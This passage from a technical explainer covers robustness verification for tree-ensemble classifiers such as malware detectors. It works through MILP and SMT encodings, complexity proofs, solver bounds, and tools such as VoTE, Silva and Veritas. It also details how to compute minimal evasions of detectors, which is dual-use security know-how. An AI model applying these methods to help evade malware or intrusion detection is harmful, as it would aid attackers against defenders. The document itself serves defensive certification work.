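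Only two cases evade detection, and both change two features. Moving x1 alone leaves a score of 0.5, and lowering x2 alone leaves 0.2. The attacker must lower x2 by 0.20, and a change of that size is also enough to move x1 in either direction, so the L-infinity distance r* is 0.20. The L1 distance adds the changes together, so the attacker prefers the shorter x1 move, and the smallest evasion is 0.25.

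### Other distances and costs

Switching to another distance changes only the objective. Suppose a fourth tree tested whether x1 is at most 0.40, with a variable p0. Moving x1 to 0.40 takes a change of 0.10, and p1 already accounts for the first 0.05, so p0 gets a weight of 0.05. Each threshold further out adds its extra distance in the same way. For L2, the program minimises the squared distance, so p1 gets 0.05² = 0.0025 and p0 gets 0.10² − 0.05² = 0.0075. The defender computes these constants in advance, so the program stays linear. For L0, the objective includes only the nearest threshold on each side of a feature's original value, which in the example gives p1 + (1 − p2) + p3. A weighted L0 distance multiplies each feature's terms by that feature's weight.

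The paper's general equations are off by one index from partway through, so anyone implementing this from the paper should rederive the weights. The objectives in its worked example are correct.

L-infinity is a maximum, so it needs an extra continuous variable b. The program minimises b under one constraint per feature, here 0.05·p1 + 0.08·(1 − p2) ≤ b and 0.20·p3 ≤ b.

Costs that depend on direction fit just as easily, because p1 and p2 already separate lowering x1 from raising it. Suppose lowering x1 costs 4 per unit, raising it costs 1 and lowering x2 costs 2. The objective becomes

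0.20·p1 + 0.08·(1 − p2) + 0.40·p3

Lowering both features now gives an objective value of 0.60, while raising x1 and lowering x2 gives 0.48. The best evasion therefore raises x1, even though x1 has to move farther in that direction. Chen and colleagues use an objective of this kind to attack their own cost-aware trees. They set each feature's weight in inverse proportion to the limit they trained with, so a feature that may move twice as far as another has half the weight per unit of change.

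The defender can add limits on the attacker as constraints. If the attacker can't lower x1, the defender fixes p1 at 0, and the smallest L1 evasion rises to 0.28. If x2 can't fall as far as 0.30, then p3 = 0 and no case in the table has a score of zero or less. The program is then infeasible, which certifies the input against every change the constraints still allow.

### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

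Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by showing that tree ensembles can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "u or not v or w", where each variable is true or false. The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. To turn a list of m clauses into an ensemble:

1. Make each variable a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true.
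2. Make each clause a tree that tests its three variables one after another. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. For "u or not v or w", it is the path where u is false, v is true and w is false.
3. Give the leaf at the end of that path the value −m, and every other leaf the value +1.

An assignment that satisfies every clause gets a score of m. If it breaks a clause, the tree for that clause contributes −m and the others add at most m − 1, so the total is at most −1. Some input therefore has a positive score exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. The conversion takes time proportional to the length of the list of clauses, so a fast algorithm for tree ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed input only requires running it through the trees, so the problem is in NP and, given the conversion above, NP-complete. Finding the nearest evasion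 is at least as hard, since it includes deciding whether any evasion exists.

This is a worst-case result, and boosting doesn't normally produce ensembles that look like lists of clauses. Chen and colleagues give a finer bound. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes at most on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. The problem is easy if either the number of trees or the number of features is small and fixed, but malware detectors have many of both.

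Limiting tree depth doesn't necessarily make the problem easier, since the reduction uses trees only three tests deep. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. A glitch occurs when a model's output jumps one way and back again as a single feature rises slightly. The worked example has one at x2 = 0.30, where the label goes from benign to malware and back as x1 rises from 0.45 to 0.59.

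Trees with a single test are an exception. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) cites a proof by Andriushchenko and Hein that exact verification takes polynomial time for boosted trees of this kind. For L-infinity, each tree depends on one feature, so the defender can find the worst value of each feature separately. In the example, the worst contribution from x1 is −0.5 once the radius exceeds 0.08, and the worst from x2 is +1 until the radius reaches 0.20, so the total stays positive up to that point.

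### How the solver narrows down the answer

MILP solvers use a method called branch and bound. It starts by dropping the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier. In the L1 example, substituting the leaf constraints turns the wrong-label constraint into

0.5 + 2.5·(p2 − p1) − 2.8·p3 ≤ 0

The fractional solution with the smallest objective, about 0.086, is p1 = p2 = 1 and p3 ≈ 0.18. No file corresponds to this solution, but every real evasion also satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the true minimum can't be below about 0.086.

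Next, the solver splits on p3. Setting p3 = 0 gives no solution, since the left-hand side is at least 0.5. With p3 = 1, the lowest fractional objective is 0.204, which becomes the new lower bound. The solver then splits on p1. Setting p1 = 1 gives a real evasion with an L1 distance of 0.25. Setting p1 = 0 gives a fractional solution at 0.206, so a better evasion might still exist in that branch. One more split shows that the best evasion there has a distance of 0.28, so the search ends with 0.25.

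As it runs, the solver tracks the objective of the best solution found so far, known as the incumbent, and the best bound, below which no solution can lie. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains that the optimum is always between the two. (Gurobi is the commercial solver that Kantchelian and colleagues used.) If the run in the example had stopped just after finding the evasion at 0.25, with the other branch still open, we would know only that the L1 evasion distance was between 0.206 and 0.25.

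### What an unfinished run proves

On large models, the solver often reaches its time limit before it can prove which evasion is smallest. The defender can then report the best bound as a certificate, because no evasion is smaller than that bound. The incumbent is only an attack, and a longer run might find a smaller one.

The solver can certify a radius before it finds any evasion. After the first split in the example, it had found no evasion, but its bound of 0.204 already ruled out any evasion with an L1 change of 0.20 or less. A defender who only wants to certify one radius can stop there. Gurobi's *BestBdStop* setting ends the run once the bound reaches a chosen value, and its documentation recommends adding a small tolerance for rounding.

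For a single L-infinity radius, the defender can also swap the objective and the constraint. The defender fixes every test whose outcome the attacker can't change within the radius, then minimises the score. At a radius of 0.10 in the example, x2 stays above 0.30, so p3 is fixed at 0. The lowest score is then 0.5, so the input is safe at that radius. If the solver runs out of time on this version, a positive lower bound on the score is still a certificate.

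Attackers can usually stop the solver sooner than defenders because they don't need proof that they have the best solution. According to Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, the solver sometimes finds the best solution early, while the gap between the two numbers is as large as 40%, and spends the rest of the run proving that nothing better exists. Chandra and colleagues likewise found some glitches in runs that hit the 5,000-second limit, although they couldn't tell whether these were the largest.

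A warm start gives the solver a known evasion to start from, usually one found by a faster attack. The solver can then discard any branch whose bound is no better than that evasion. This can save a lot of time, but the warm start itself only supplies an upper bound on the size of the smallest evasion.

Even a finished run leaves a small gap, because Gurobi's default *MIPGap* setting stops the solver when the incumbent and the bound differ by less than 0.01% of the incumbent. This hardly matters for an average over many files, but the defender should still use the bound to certify an exact radius.

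### Rounding errors

*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) says exact search guarantees that any solution is a genuine evasion and that the model is provably robust if there is no solution. With a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, both guarantees hold only up to a tolerance. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* lists default tolerances of 10⁻⁶ for constraints and 10⁻⁵ for integer variables, so the solver accepts 0.99999 as 1. An error of that size in a test variable moves a little weight from one leaf to another. Across 1,000 trees whose leaf values differ by about 1, these errors could shift the computed score by as much as 0.01.

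The defender can catch a false evasion by running the vector through the actual detector, but a false certificate is much harder to notice because there is no vector to test. The usual precaution is to tighten the tolerances to 10⁻⁹, which Gurobi recommends when a program is on the border of infeasibility. The defender can also shift the wrong-label constraint in the attacker's favour, for instance by counting any score below 0.001 as an evasion.

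Work on explanations shifts it in the opposite direction. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, such as the extra income that would get a loan approved. They require the new class to win by a margin of 10⁻⁷, down from 10⁻⁴ in earlier software. The margin makes sense for them because advice to a loan applicant has to work, but a certificate that used it would miss any evasion whose score falls within the margin.

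Strict inequalities cause a related problem. Raising x1 past 0.58 takes a change of more than 0.08, but there is no smallest number above 0.08. Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 10⁻⁴, about the size of the solver's tolerance, to such moves. The reported distance can then be slightly too large, so a careful defender would subtract the guard before claiming a radius.

The result is still not a formal proof. Gurobi acknowledges in its manual that its solver can't prove mathematically that a solution to a mixed-integer program is optimal. A certificate from such a solver therefore also depends on the solver's code and arithmetic being correct.

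### The first experiment, on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues presented their method in 2016 and tested it on images of handwritten 2s and 6s from MNIST. Images avoid the feature-extraction problem because each of the 784 pixels is a feature and can change independently. They trained seven models, including an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. The two linear models had a test error of 1.5%, and the others had 0.20% to 0.25%. They searched for the smallest evasions from 100 test images that every model classified correctly.

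The boosted trees and the random forest were the most brittle models under all four distances. Chen and colleagues later repeated the measurement on the same two digits for their work on cost-aware trees and found that ordinary boosted trees had an average L-infinity evasion distance of 0.061, or about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white.

Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact distances for the trees and the linear models, but they had only attack results for the neural network and the support vector machine. The comparison with those two models is therefore less certain, because better attacks might have shown them to be more brittle.

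They also tried to harden the boosted trees with a method they called adversarial boosting. Before training each new tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to bring it as close as possible to being misclassified, or to get it misclassified. They then added the modified images to the training set with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million modified images, but each tree was trained on no more than 24,000 examples.

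MILP would have been far too slow for this. Chen and colleagues, in their work on cost-aware trees, say that computing one evasion can take up to an hour. Kantchelian and colleagues instead used a greedy attack that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score the most. On the three-tree example, it would first lower x2, which reduces the score by 2.8, and then change x1. To find the best change, the attack goes through each tree once and abandons any path that would require changing two features. For a model with |f| tests, each step takes on the order of |f| log |f| operations. Trying every possible change separately would multiply the work by roughly the number of trees.

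The hardened model had trees of depth 6 and a test error of 0.20%, slightly lower than the original's. It was also much harder to verify, and the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core processor. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore warm-started the solver with evasions from the greedy attack, let it run for an hour and reported the best solution.

By this measure, the hardened model withstood L0 changes better than any other model in the comparison, but it did worse than the original trees against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes. For those three distances, the solver found closer evasions than the original model's exact minimum, which proves that robustness fell. The L0 improvement is less certain because it rests on unfinished runs, and a longer search might have found evasions with fewer changed pixels. A defender who hardens a detector against one kind of change should also measure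 its robustness to the others.

### Smaller programs and newer solvers

How quickly a solver finishes depends heavily on how the defender writes the program. Parmentier and Vidal recommend using few binary variables and a tight relaxation, one whose fractional optimum is close to the true optimum. The example's first relaxation was loose, with a bound of 0.086 against a true minimum of 0.25. On a large model, a loose relaxation makes the solver split many more times.

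Parmentier and Vidal's formulation uses one binary variable for each level of a tree to record whether the input goes left or right there. A balanced tree with 32 leaves then needs five binary variables, where the older encoding can need 31. LightGBM tends to grow lopsided trees with more levels, so the saving would be smaller for EMBER models. Continuous variables track the feature values and keep them consistent with the chosen branches. Parmentier and Vidal found optimal answers within seconds on ensembles of hundreds of trees and datasets with more than fifty features.

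Another way to shrink the program is to leave out most of the constraints at first. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017), which looks for the input with the highest score, adds a constraint only when a candidate solution violates it. It finds violations by following the candidate down each tree. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* mentions a program, limited to binary features and binary tree outputs, that ran about four times as fast as the encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues.

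Khouna and colleagues replace MILP with constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that can't be part of any solution. For each numerical feature, one integer variable records which interval between thresholds the value falls in. They compared this method with Parmentier and Vidal's MILP on ten datasets, using ensembles of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5 and a limit of 900 seconds per input. Both methods proved the optimum for more than 99% of inputs. For random forests that average class probabilities, the median time on a spam dataset with 57 features was 11.6 seconds with constraint programming and 61.9 seconds with MILP. On a phishing dataset with 30 features, the medians were 2.1 and 6.8 seconds. Most of the difference came from setting up the program, and the solving times were similar.

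Only half of the nearest inputs on the spam dataset passed a test for resembling normal data. Khouna and colleagues could make them all pass by adding a second set of trees as a constraint, which raised the median time for constraint programming to 43.4 seconds. A certificate shouldn't rely on such a constraint or on other patterns in the training data.

Larger models take much longer. Exact verification with MILP took Chen and colleagues around ten minutes per image on 200 boosted trees trained to recognise all ten digits. For verification, they turned to lower bounds that are faster to compute.

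## Faster verification by bounding and by search

A rough lower bound on the score is often enough to certify a file, so a defender with thousands of files to check rarely needs to find the smallest evasion for each one. In their verification paper, Chen and colleagues compute such bounds in seconds on models where MILP takes minutes or hours. Other researchers keep the search exact but organise it around the structure of the trees.

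### Leaf boxes and the exact check of one tree

The tests on the path from the root to a leaf determine the leaf's box. The root's box is the whole feature space. When a node tests whether feature j is at most η, its left child gets the part of the node's box where this is true, and its right child gets the rest. One pass down the tree therefore gives every leaf's box as an interval (l_j, r_j] for each feature j.

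The smallest change that moves an input x into a box is easy to find, because we can treat each feature separately:

- δ_j = 0 if x_j already lies in the interval
- δ_j = x_j − r_j if x_j is above it
- δ_j = l_j − x_j if x_j is below it

The L-infinity distance to the leaf is the largest δ_j. For a single tree, r* is the distance to the nearest leaf with the wrong label. Suppose tree 1 of the malware detector from the first section, which tests entropy and imports, were the whole detector. The file at (0.90, 0.06) is 0.05 from the low-entropy leaf, whose value is −0.9, and 0.04 from the leaf for high entropy and many imports, whose value is +0.3. With a threshold of zero, only the low-entropy leaf counts as benign, so r* is 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.5 makes both leaves benign and reduces r* to 0.04.

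Any other way of reaching the leaf changes each feature j by at least δ_j, so the same vector also gives the L0, L1 and L2 distances and any weighted cost. For a tree with n nodes and d features, computing all the boxes takes on the order of nd steps. Chen and colleagues reduce this to the order of n steps by updating the distance on the way down the tree, since each test affects only one feature.

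### Adding up the worst leaves

No single leaf decides an ensemble's label, but the verifier can compute the crude bound from the first section using only the leaf boxes. This bound is the sum of the lowest values the attacker can reach in each tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) prove in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that a bound of this kind is sound. Computing it takes one pass over the leaves, so the work grows in proportion to the number of trees.

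The example from the MILP section shows how loose this bound can be. Trees A and B test x1 at 0.45 and 0.58, tree C tests x2 at 0.30, and the input is (0.50, 0.50).

| L-infinity radius | Worst leaves of A, B and C | Sum | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | +1, +1, +1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | −1.5, +1, +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| above 0.08 but below 0.20 | −1.5, −1.5, +1 | **−2** | 0.5 |
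| 0.20 or more | −1.5, −1.5, −1.8 | −4.8 | −2.3 |

The sum certifies the input only up to a radius of 0.08, although r* is 0.20. Beyond 0.08, the sum combines the leaf of A that needs x1 at or below 0.45 with the leaf of B that needs x1 above 0.58, although no input can meet both conditions. In a detector with hundreds of trees, many trees test the same features, and the sum uses the feature values that most help the attacker in each tree separately.

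### Merging compatible trees

A tighter bound must account for which leaves a single input can reach together. Two leaves are compatible if their boxes overlap. A larger set of leaves is compatible if every pair is, because boxes that overlap in pairs always have a region in common. On each feature, every interval overlaps the one with the highest lower end, so all the intervals extend past that end and a value just above it lies in all of them.

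Chen and colleagues represent this as a graph. Each leaf that the attacker can reach is a node, and an edge connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that all have edges to each other. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique has at most one leaf from each tree. Some input in the attacker's box can reach a combination of one leaf from every tree exactly when those leaves form a clique. The original input is safe if no such clique has a score on the wrong side of the threshold.

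Listing every clique would take too long on a large model, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups. Merging A and B removes the impossible pair, worth −3, and leaves three compatible pairs, worth −0.5 when x1 is at most 0.45, 2 when it is between 0.45 and 0.58, and −0.5 when it is higher. The merged pair behaves like one tree with three leaves, so the verifier can add its worst value to C's worst value. The total is 0.5 until the radius reaches 0.20, so this bound certifies every radius below r*.

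The choice of trees to merge matters. Merging A with C instead would not tighten the bound, because those trees test different features and all their leaves are compatible. The impossible combination of A and B would remain, and the bound would still fail above 0.08.

The method's two settings are T, the number of trees in each group, and L, the number of rounds of merging. Each final group covers T^L of the original trees. After the last round, the verifier adds up the worst value of each group. Merging can take a lot of computation. For trees with 31 leaves, as in the original EMBER baseline, two trees have up to 961 pairs, four trees have up to 923,521 combinations, and eight have more than 850 billion. If the attacker's box is small, that and conflicts between leaves remove most of these, but each round is still much harder than the one before. The defender can stop after any round and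 keep a valid bound, and the answer is exact if merging continues until one group is left.

Chen and colleagues also tried a way to use the edges that takes less computation. The verifier searches for the worst chain of leaves in which each leaf is compatible with the next, instead of adding up the worst value of each group. In the example, the resulting bound is exact if the trees come in the order A, B, C. If C comes between A and B, the verifier never checks whether the leaves from A and B are compatible, and the bound is no better than the plain sum.

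### How close the bounds come

Each run of the method gives a yes-or-no result for one box, so Chen and colleagues ran it ten times per input, raising or lowering the radius each time, to find the largest radius it could certify. The table compares this radius with the exact distance computed by MILP for five boosted models. "Robust" models come from a training method that chooses splits to resist changes to the features.

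| Model | Trees | Exact r* | MILP time | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.29 s |
| Forest cover types | 80 | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.39 s |
| MNIST digits | 200 | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.14 s |
| MNIST digits, robust | 200 | 0.264 | 615 s | 0.253 | 12.6 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 200 | 0.091 | 41 min | 0.071 | 18.0 s |

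All figures are averages per input, and the times for the bounds include all ten runs. On HIGGS, the certified radius is 79% of the exact distance, and computing it is about 3,000 times as fast. The percentages are approximate because Chen and colleagues computed the bounds on 500 inputs but ran MILP, which was very slow on these models, on only 50. The bound was at least 79% of the exact distance on all nine ordinary models in their experiments except the one for web spam.

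On the robust MNIST model, 78% of the test images were certified at a radius of 0.2. The exact distance, r*, averages 0.264 for this model, so even a bound that is a few percent too low can certify most images. A loose bound fails to certify more inputs when many have an r* just above the radius the defender wants to certify.

The linear programming (LP) relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirement from MILP, was slow and gave a loose bound. On HIGGS, it took 50 minutes and certified an average radius of 0.00035, about an eighth of the exact distance. The relaxation allows an input to be partly in one leaf and partly in another, and in a large ensemble many small fractions can add up to a change of label. Merging avoids this because it uses only whole leaves.

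Chains of compatible leaves brought small improvements, but their effect on running time varied. On HIGGS, they raised the certified radius from 0.0022 to 0.0023 but took 22.1 seconds instead of 1.29. On robust MNIST, they reached the exact average of 0.264 in 7.74 seconds, faster than the original method, because Chen and colleagues could use fewer rounds of merging.

All of this works for any box, including one with separate limits for each feature and direction. The verifier only has to check which leaves overlap the new box. Chen and colleagues use this to check whether changing only one pixel could change an image's label. For a malware detector, the same check could identify header fields that an attacker can't use on their own to evade detection.

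### Logical solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that satisfy a mixture of logical conditions and linear inequalities. VeriGB, the tool behind *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, writes each leaf as the tests on its path together with its value, and each tree as a choice between its leaves. Tree A of the example becomes

(x1′ ≤ 0.45 and a = −1.5) or (x1′ > 0.45 and a = 1)

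where a is the value that the tree contributes. The formula also requires that x′ lie within the attacker's radius and that the label be wrong, so any solution is an evasion. Before calling the solver, VeriGB removes leaves that the attacker can't reach. It handles L-infinity, L1 and other linear distances.

The method is complete, but a run that hits the time limit gives no bound. On MNIST models with 100 trees, VeriGB failed to finish within ten minutes for 0.5% of the images when the trees had depth 3, and for 60% when they had depth 10, even though each pixel could change by only one of its 255 steps. On models that predict house prices, 16% of the runs timed out with 500 trees and none did with fewer, but the attacker could change only six features.

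Shallow trees were also more robust. Among MNIST models with similar accuracy, VeriGB certified 53% of the images for 100 trees of depth 4 and 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. The second model had no timeouts, so timeouts don't explain its lower percentage. Confident predictions weren't always robust. VeriGB found a barely visible change to an image of a 1 that switched the model's prediction from 1 with 95% confidence to 7 with 90% confidence.

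### Splitting the input space

VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool, originally listed every combination of leaves that an input could reach. It went through the trees one by one and dropped a combination as soon as its box became empty. This was practical for problems with few features. For a vehicle-collision task with six features, checking all 3,000 test inputs took 511 seconds for 25 boosted trees of depth 15 and 42 minutes for a random forest with 25 trees of depth 20. A forest of the same size trained with added noisy copies of the data was slightly more robust but took almost 15 hours to verify, possibly because its branches were longer.

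Later versions of VoTE avoid most of this listing. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the procedure in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. VoTE first bounds the output over the whole box. The box passes if only the correct label is possible and fails if the correct label is impossible. Otherwise, VoTE splits the box along the leaves of one tree and checks each part in the same way. In the three-tree example at a radius of 0.10, the first bound is −2, which is inconclusive, so VoTE splits the box at 0.45. The two parts each have a lowest score of 0.5, so both pass without further splits along the leaves of B or C.

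Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also use the boxes that fail verification. Their system collects these regions, where small changes to known network traffic would fool an intrusion detector, and flags new traffic in or near them. It detected at least 98% of evasion attempts in four case studies. The system acts as a second detector but doesn't certify that the first is robust, since an attacker might find a region missing from the collection.

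*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, a tool that also works with boxes. Abstract interpretation is a technique for analysing programs that tracks a whole set of possible values instead of running the program on one input at a time. Silva stacks the trees by attaching the second tree to every leaf of the first, the third to every leaf of the second, and so on, so each path through the stack fixes a leaf in every tree (*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, 2021). The stack grows exponentially, so Silva uses several shortcuts to avoid exploring all of it.

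*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes both tools as sound and complete for trees whose tests each use one feature. It contrasts them with the program analysis of Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, which can be extended to ensembles but isn't complete.

The review also reports that Silva is generally faster than VoTE and handles larger models. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, dispute this because the earlier comparison used different models and time limits for the two tools. They reran both tools on the models that Ranzato and Zanella had trained, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. VoTE was as fast or faster on all ten models and left slightly fewer images undecided. Its speed advantage was modest, but it used far less memory. On a forest with 75 trees of depth 5, VoTE took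 7,860 seconds and used 68 megabytes, while Silva took 9,710 seconds and used about 51 gigabytes. This comparison comes from VoTE's own developers, but it is fairer than the earlier one.

Low memory use makes it practical to check many files at once. With 32 processor cores, VoTE ran 26.5 times as fast on the slowest model, although 11 more images hit the time limit.

### Boosted trees, forests and the number of features

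In the same experiments, verification left 84 images undecided for the random forest with 75 trees of depth 5, but took two seconds on the whole test set for a boosted model with the same number and depth of trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found boosted trees easier to verify than forests. Verification times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds and grew exponentially with model size. Its models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the kind of ensemble may not explain the difference.

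There is another reason not to assume that a boosted malware detector will be easy to verify. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained their boosted models with CatBoost, which by default uses the same test at every node of a given depth. A CatBoost tree of depth 5 therefore contains at most five different tests, while an ordinary tree of the same depth can contain up to 31. LightGBM doesn't have this restriction.

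The number of features matters at least as much. VoTE checked ten safety rules on models for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 200 trees of depth 10, and most rules took about a second per model. These models have only a few inputs, whereas an MNIST image has 784 pixels. The aircraft test also shows that clean training data doesn't prove a model follows the rules. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had removed from the training data every example that broke a rule, yet VoTE found violations in several of the trained models.

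### Searching for the worst score first

Merging treats every part of the graph alike, even though most combinations of leaves don't help the attacker. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) argue that Chen and colleagues' method takes such large steps that it often stalls after a few, that much of its work doesn't improve the bound, and that it produces an actual evasion only if it runs to the end.

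The tool Veritas chooses one leaf per tree, in order. For each partial choice, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the lowest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. This sum is a lower bound on the final score. Veritas always extends the partial choice with the lowest bound, as in A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

In the three-tree example at a radius of 0.25, Veritas starts with a bound of −4.8 before choosing any leaves. Choosing either leaf of A raises the bound to −2.3. The low leaf contributes −1.5 and forces B to contribute +1, while C can contribute −1.8. The high leaf contributes +1, while B and C can contribute −1.5 and −1.8. Veritas follows the low leaf, completes the combination at −2.3 and can read an evasion such as (0.45, 0.30) from the box that the three leaves share. It doesn't need to explore the high leaf, because no combination there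 can score lower.

If the search runs out of time, the lowest score still possible among the open choices is a valid lower bound. Veritas can also give less weight to the trees it hasn't reached yet, so that it completes combinations sooner. Each completed combination corresponds to a real input, so the same run gives the defender both an attack and a bound.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 per digit, allowing ten seconds for each bound. Veritas found a tighter bound on the score in all 12,600 calculations, and in 59% of them it reached merging's best bound more than 1,000 times as fast. The tighter bounds led to a larger certified distance in only 15.5% of cases and the same distance in the rest, because a certificate depends on which side of the threshold the bound falls. Veritas also proved its distance was the best possible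 in 99% of cases, which merging could rarely do.

The advantage was larger on harder problems. For randomly generated boxes and models with up to 500 trees, Veritas found the exact worst score three to five times as often. When it didn't find the exact score, its upper and lower bounds were usually much closer together.

Veritas can also reject partial choices that break a constraint. Devos and colleagues trained a model to predict a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description, then asked which few words would raise the prediction most. For a title with "live", "breaking", "news" and "war", adding "big" and "trailers" raised the predicted views a hundredfold. A malware defender could limit the number of added imports in the same way.

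Research on exact searches for the worst score has since moved from single inputs to the whole model. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many regions of the input space contain a point where changing selected features would alter the score by more than a set amount. It tests models with 10 to 100 trees and a maximum depth of 6. For questions about a single input, it still lists abstract interpretation, dynamic programming and cliques as the main techniques.

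Chandra and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' verifier on about 2,200 inputs to a model from the original paper, and it reported 258 robustness violations. In 35 of these, the ball around the input contained training points with different labels, so a model that fits its training data couldn't have been robust there. A defender who sees many failures should check for such conflicting labels before attributing the failures to the model.

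### Distances other than L-infinity

An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full radius at once. With L1 or L2, changing one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. In the example, an L1 budget of 0.22 is enough to reach the low leaf of A or the low leaf of C, but not both, because together they require 0.25. Checking leaves in pairs against the budget therefore does not work in general, and the verifier has to compute the distance to the region that all the leaves share.

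This makes the problem hard even for stumps, the single-test trees for which *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives a fast exact method under L-infinity. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for L1, L2 and every other finite norm with p above zero. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited bag. Here the bag is the attacker's budget, and each item is a feature change that uses some of the budget and affects the score. Verifying stumps is easy again under L0, because every changed feature uses the same amount of the budget and the attacker can pick the most harmful changes.

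The same paper gives a sound bound based on a standard method for knapsack problems. The verifier divides the budget into small units and fills in a table of the largest drop in score possible with each number of units, adding one feature at a time. In the example, with L1 units of 0.02 and each change rounded down to a whole number of units, lowering x1 to 0.45 uses 2 units and lowering x2 to 0.30 uses 10. An evasion needs both changes, so the bound is 12 units, or 0.24, compared with a true minimum of 0.25. Smaller units would give a tighter bound but a larger table.

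Smoothing changes the detector itself. It adds random noise to the features and labels a file malicious if the original model does so for more than half of the noisy versions. A small change to the file can shift this share only slightly, so a large enough majority certifies that the label will stay the same. For most models, the defender has to estimate the share by sampling, but *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth et al., 2022) shows how to calculate it exactly for stumps. If the noise in each feature is independent, so are the features' contributions to the score, and dynamic programming can calculate the exact distribution of their sum.

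For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a share p above one half gives a certified L2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, the noise has a 52% chance of moving the example's x1 past one of its thresholds and a 2.3% chance of moving its x2 to 0.30 or below. Evasion requires both changes, so p is about 98.8% and the certified radius is 0.226.

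This is larger than the original model's L2 evasion distance of 0.206, which is possible because the certificate applies only to the smoothed detector. The defender has to deploy that version to benefit from the certificate. The exact calculation also requires each tree to use only one feature. Features interact in a tree with 31 leaves, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a model like the EMBER baseline.

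### Attacks as upper bounds

The upper bound that an attack gives on r* is loose if the attack is weak. Chen and colleagues ran a general-purpose attack that uses only the model's labels, and on HIGGS it found evasions with an average size of 0.015. The exact average of r* was 0.0028, so the attack overstated the model's robustness by a factor of about five.

Attacks that use the trees do better. LT-Attack, the method in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, starts from any evasion and checks the leaf combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree. It moves to one that still evades and is closer to the original input, and repeats this until no such neighbour exists. It is much faster than MILP but can stop before finding the closest evasion. In the example, suppose it reaches the evasion that raises x1 and lowers x2, at an L1 distance of 0.28. The best evasion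 lowers both features, at a distance of 0.25, but reaching it requires changing the leaves of A and B together. No change to a single leaf leads to another evasion, so the attack stops at 0.28.

A defender who attacks a whole test set can reuse what earlier attacks found. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that evasions of the same model tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 evasions on each of two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the evasions. Their method first attacks a small sample of inputs and ranks the features by how often the evasions change them. For every later input, it fixes the rarely changed features at their original values, prunes the branches that these values rule out, and runs MILP or Veritas on the smaller trees.

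An evasion of the pruned model also works on the full model, because the fixed features keep it on branches that pruning left in place. If the search of the pruned model finds nothing, an evasion that changes one of the fixed features might still exist, so only a search of the full model can certify a file. Cascioli and colleagues therefore offer a mixed version that searches the full model whenever the pruned search finds no evasion. Their methods were 7.7 times as fast on average, and up to 35 times as fast.

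### Putting the methods together

The methods in the table are sound, apart from rounding errors, but they differ in what they can cover and how they fail.

| Method | Complete? | Changes it handles | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of worst leaves | No | Any box | Combines leaves that no input can reach together |
| Merging | Only if it merges all the trees | Any box | Later rounds need too much time or memory |
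| LP relaxation | No | Same as MILP | Loose, and nearly as slow as MILP |
| VeriGB | Yes | L-infinity, L1 and other linear distances | Times out without a bound |
| VoTE | Yes | Any box | Times out without a bound |
| Silva | Yes | Any box | Runs out of memory or time |
| Veritas | Yes | Boxes, plus constraints such as a limit on the number of changes | Leaves a gap between its bounds |
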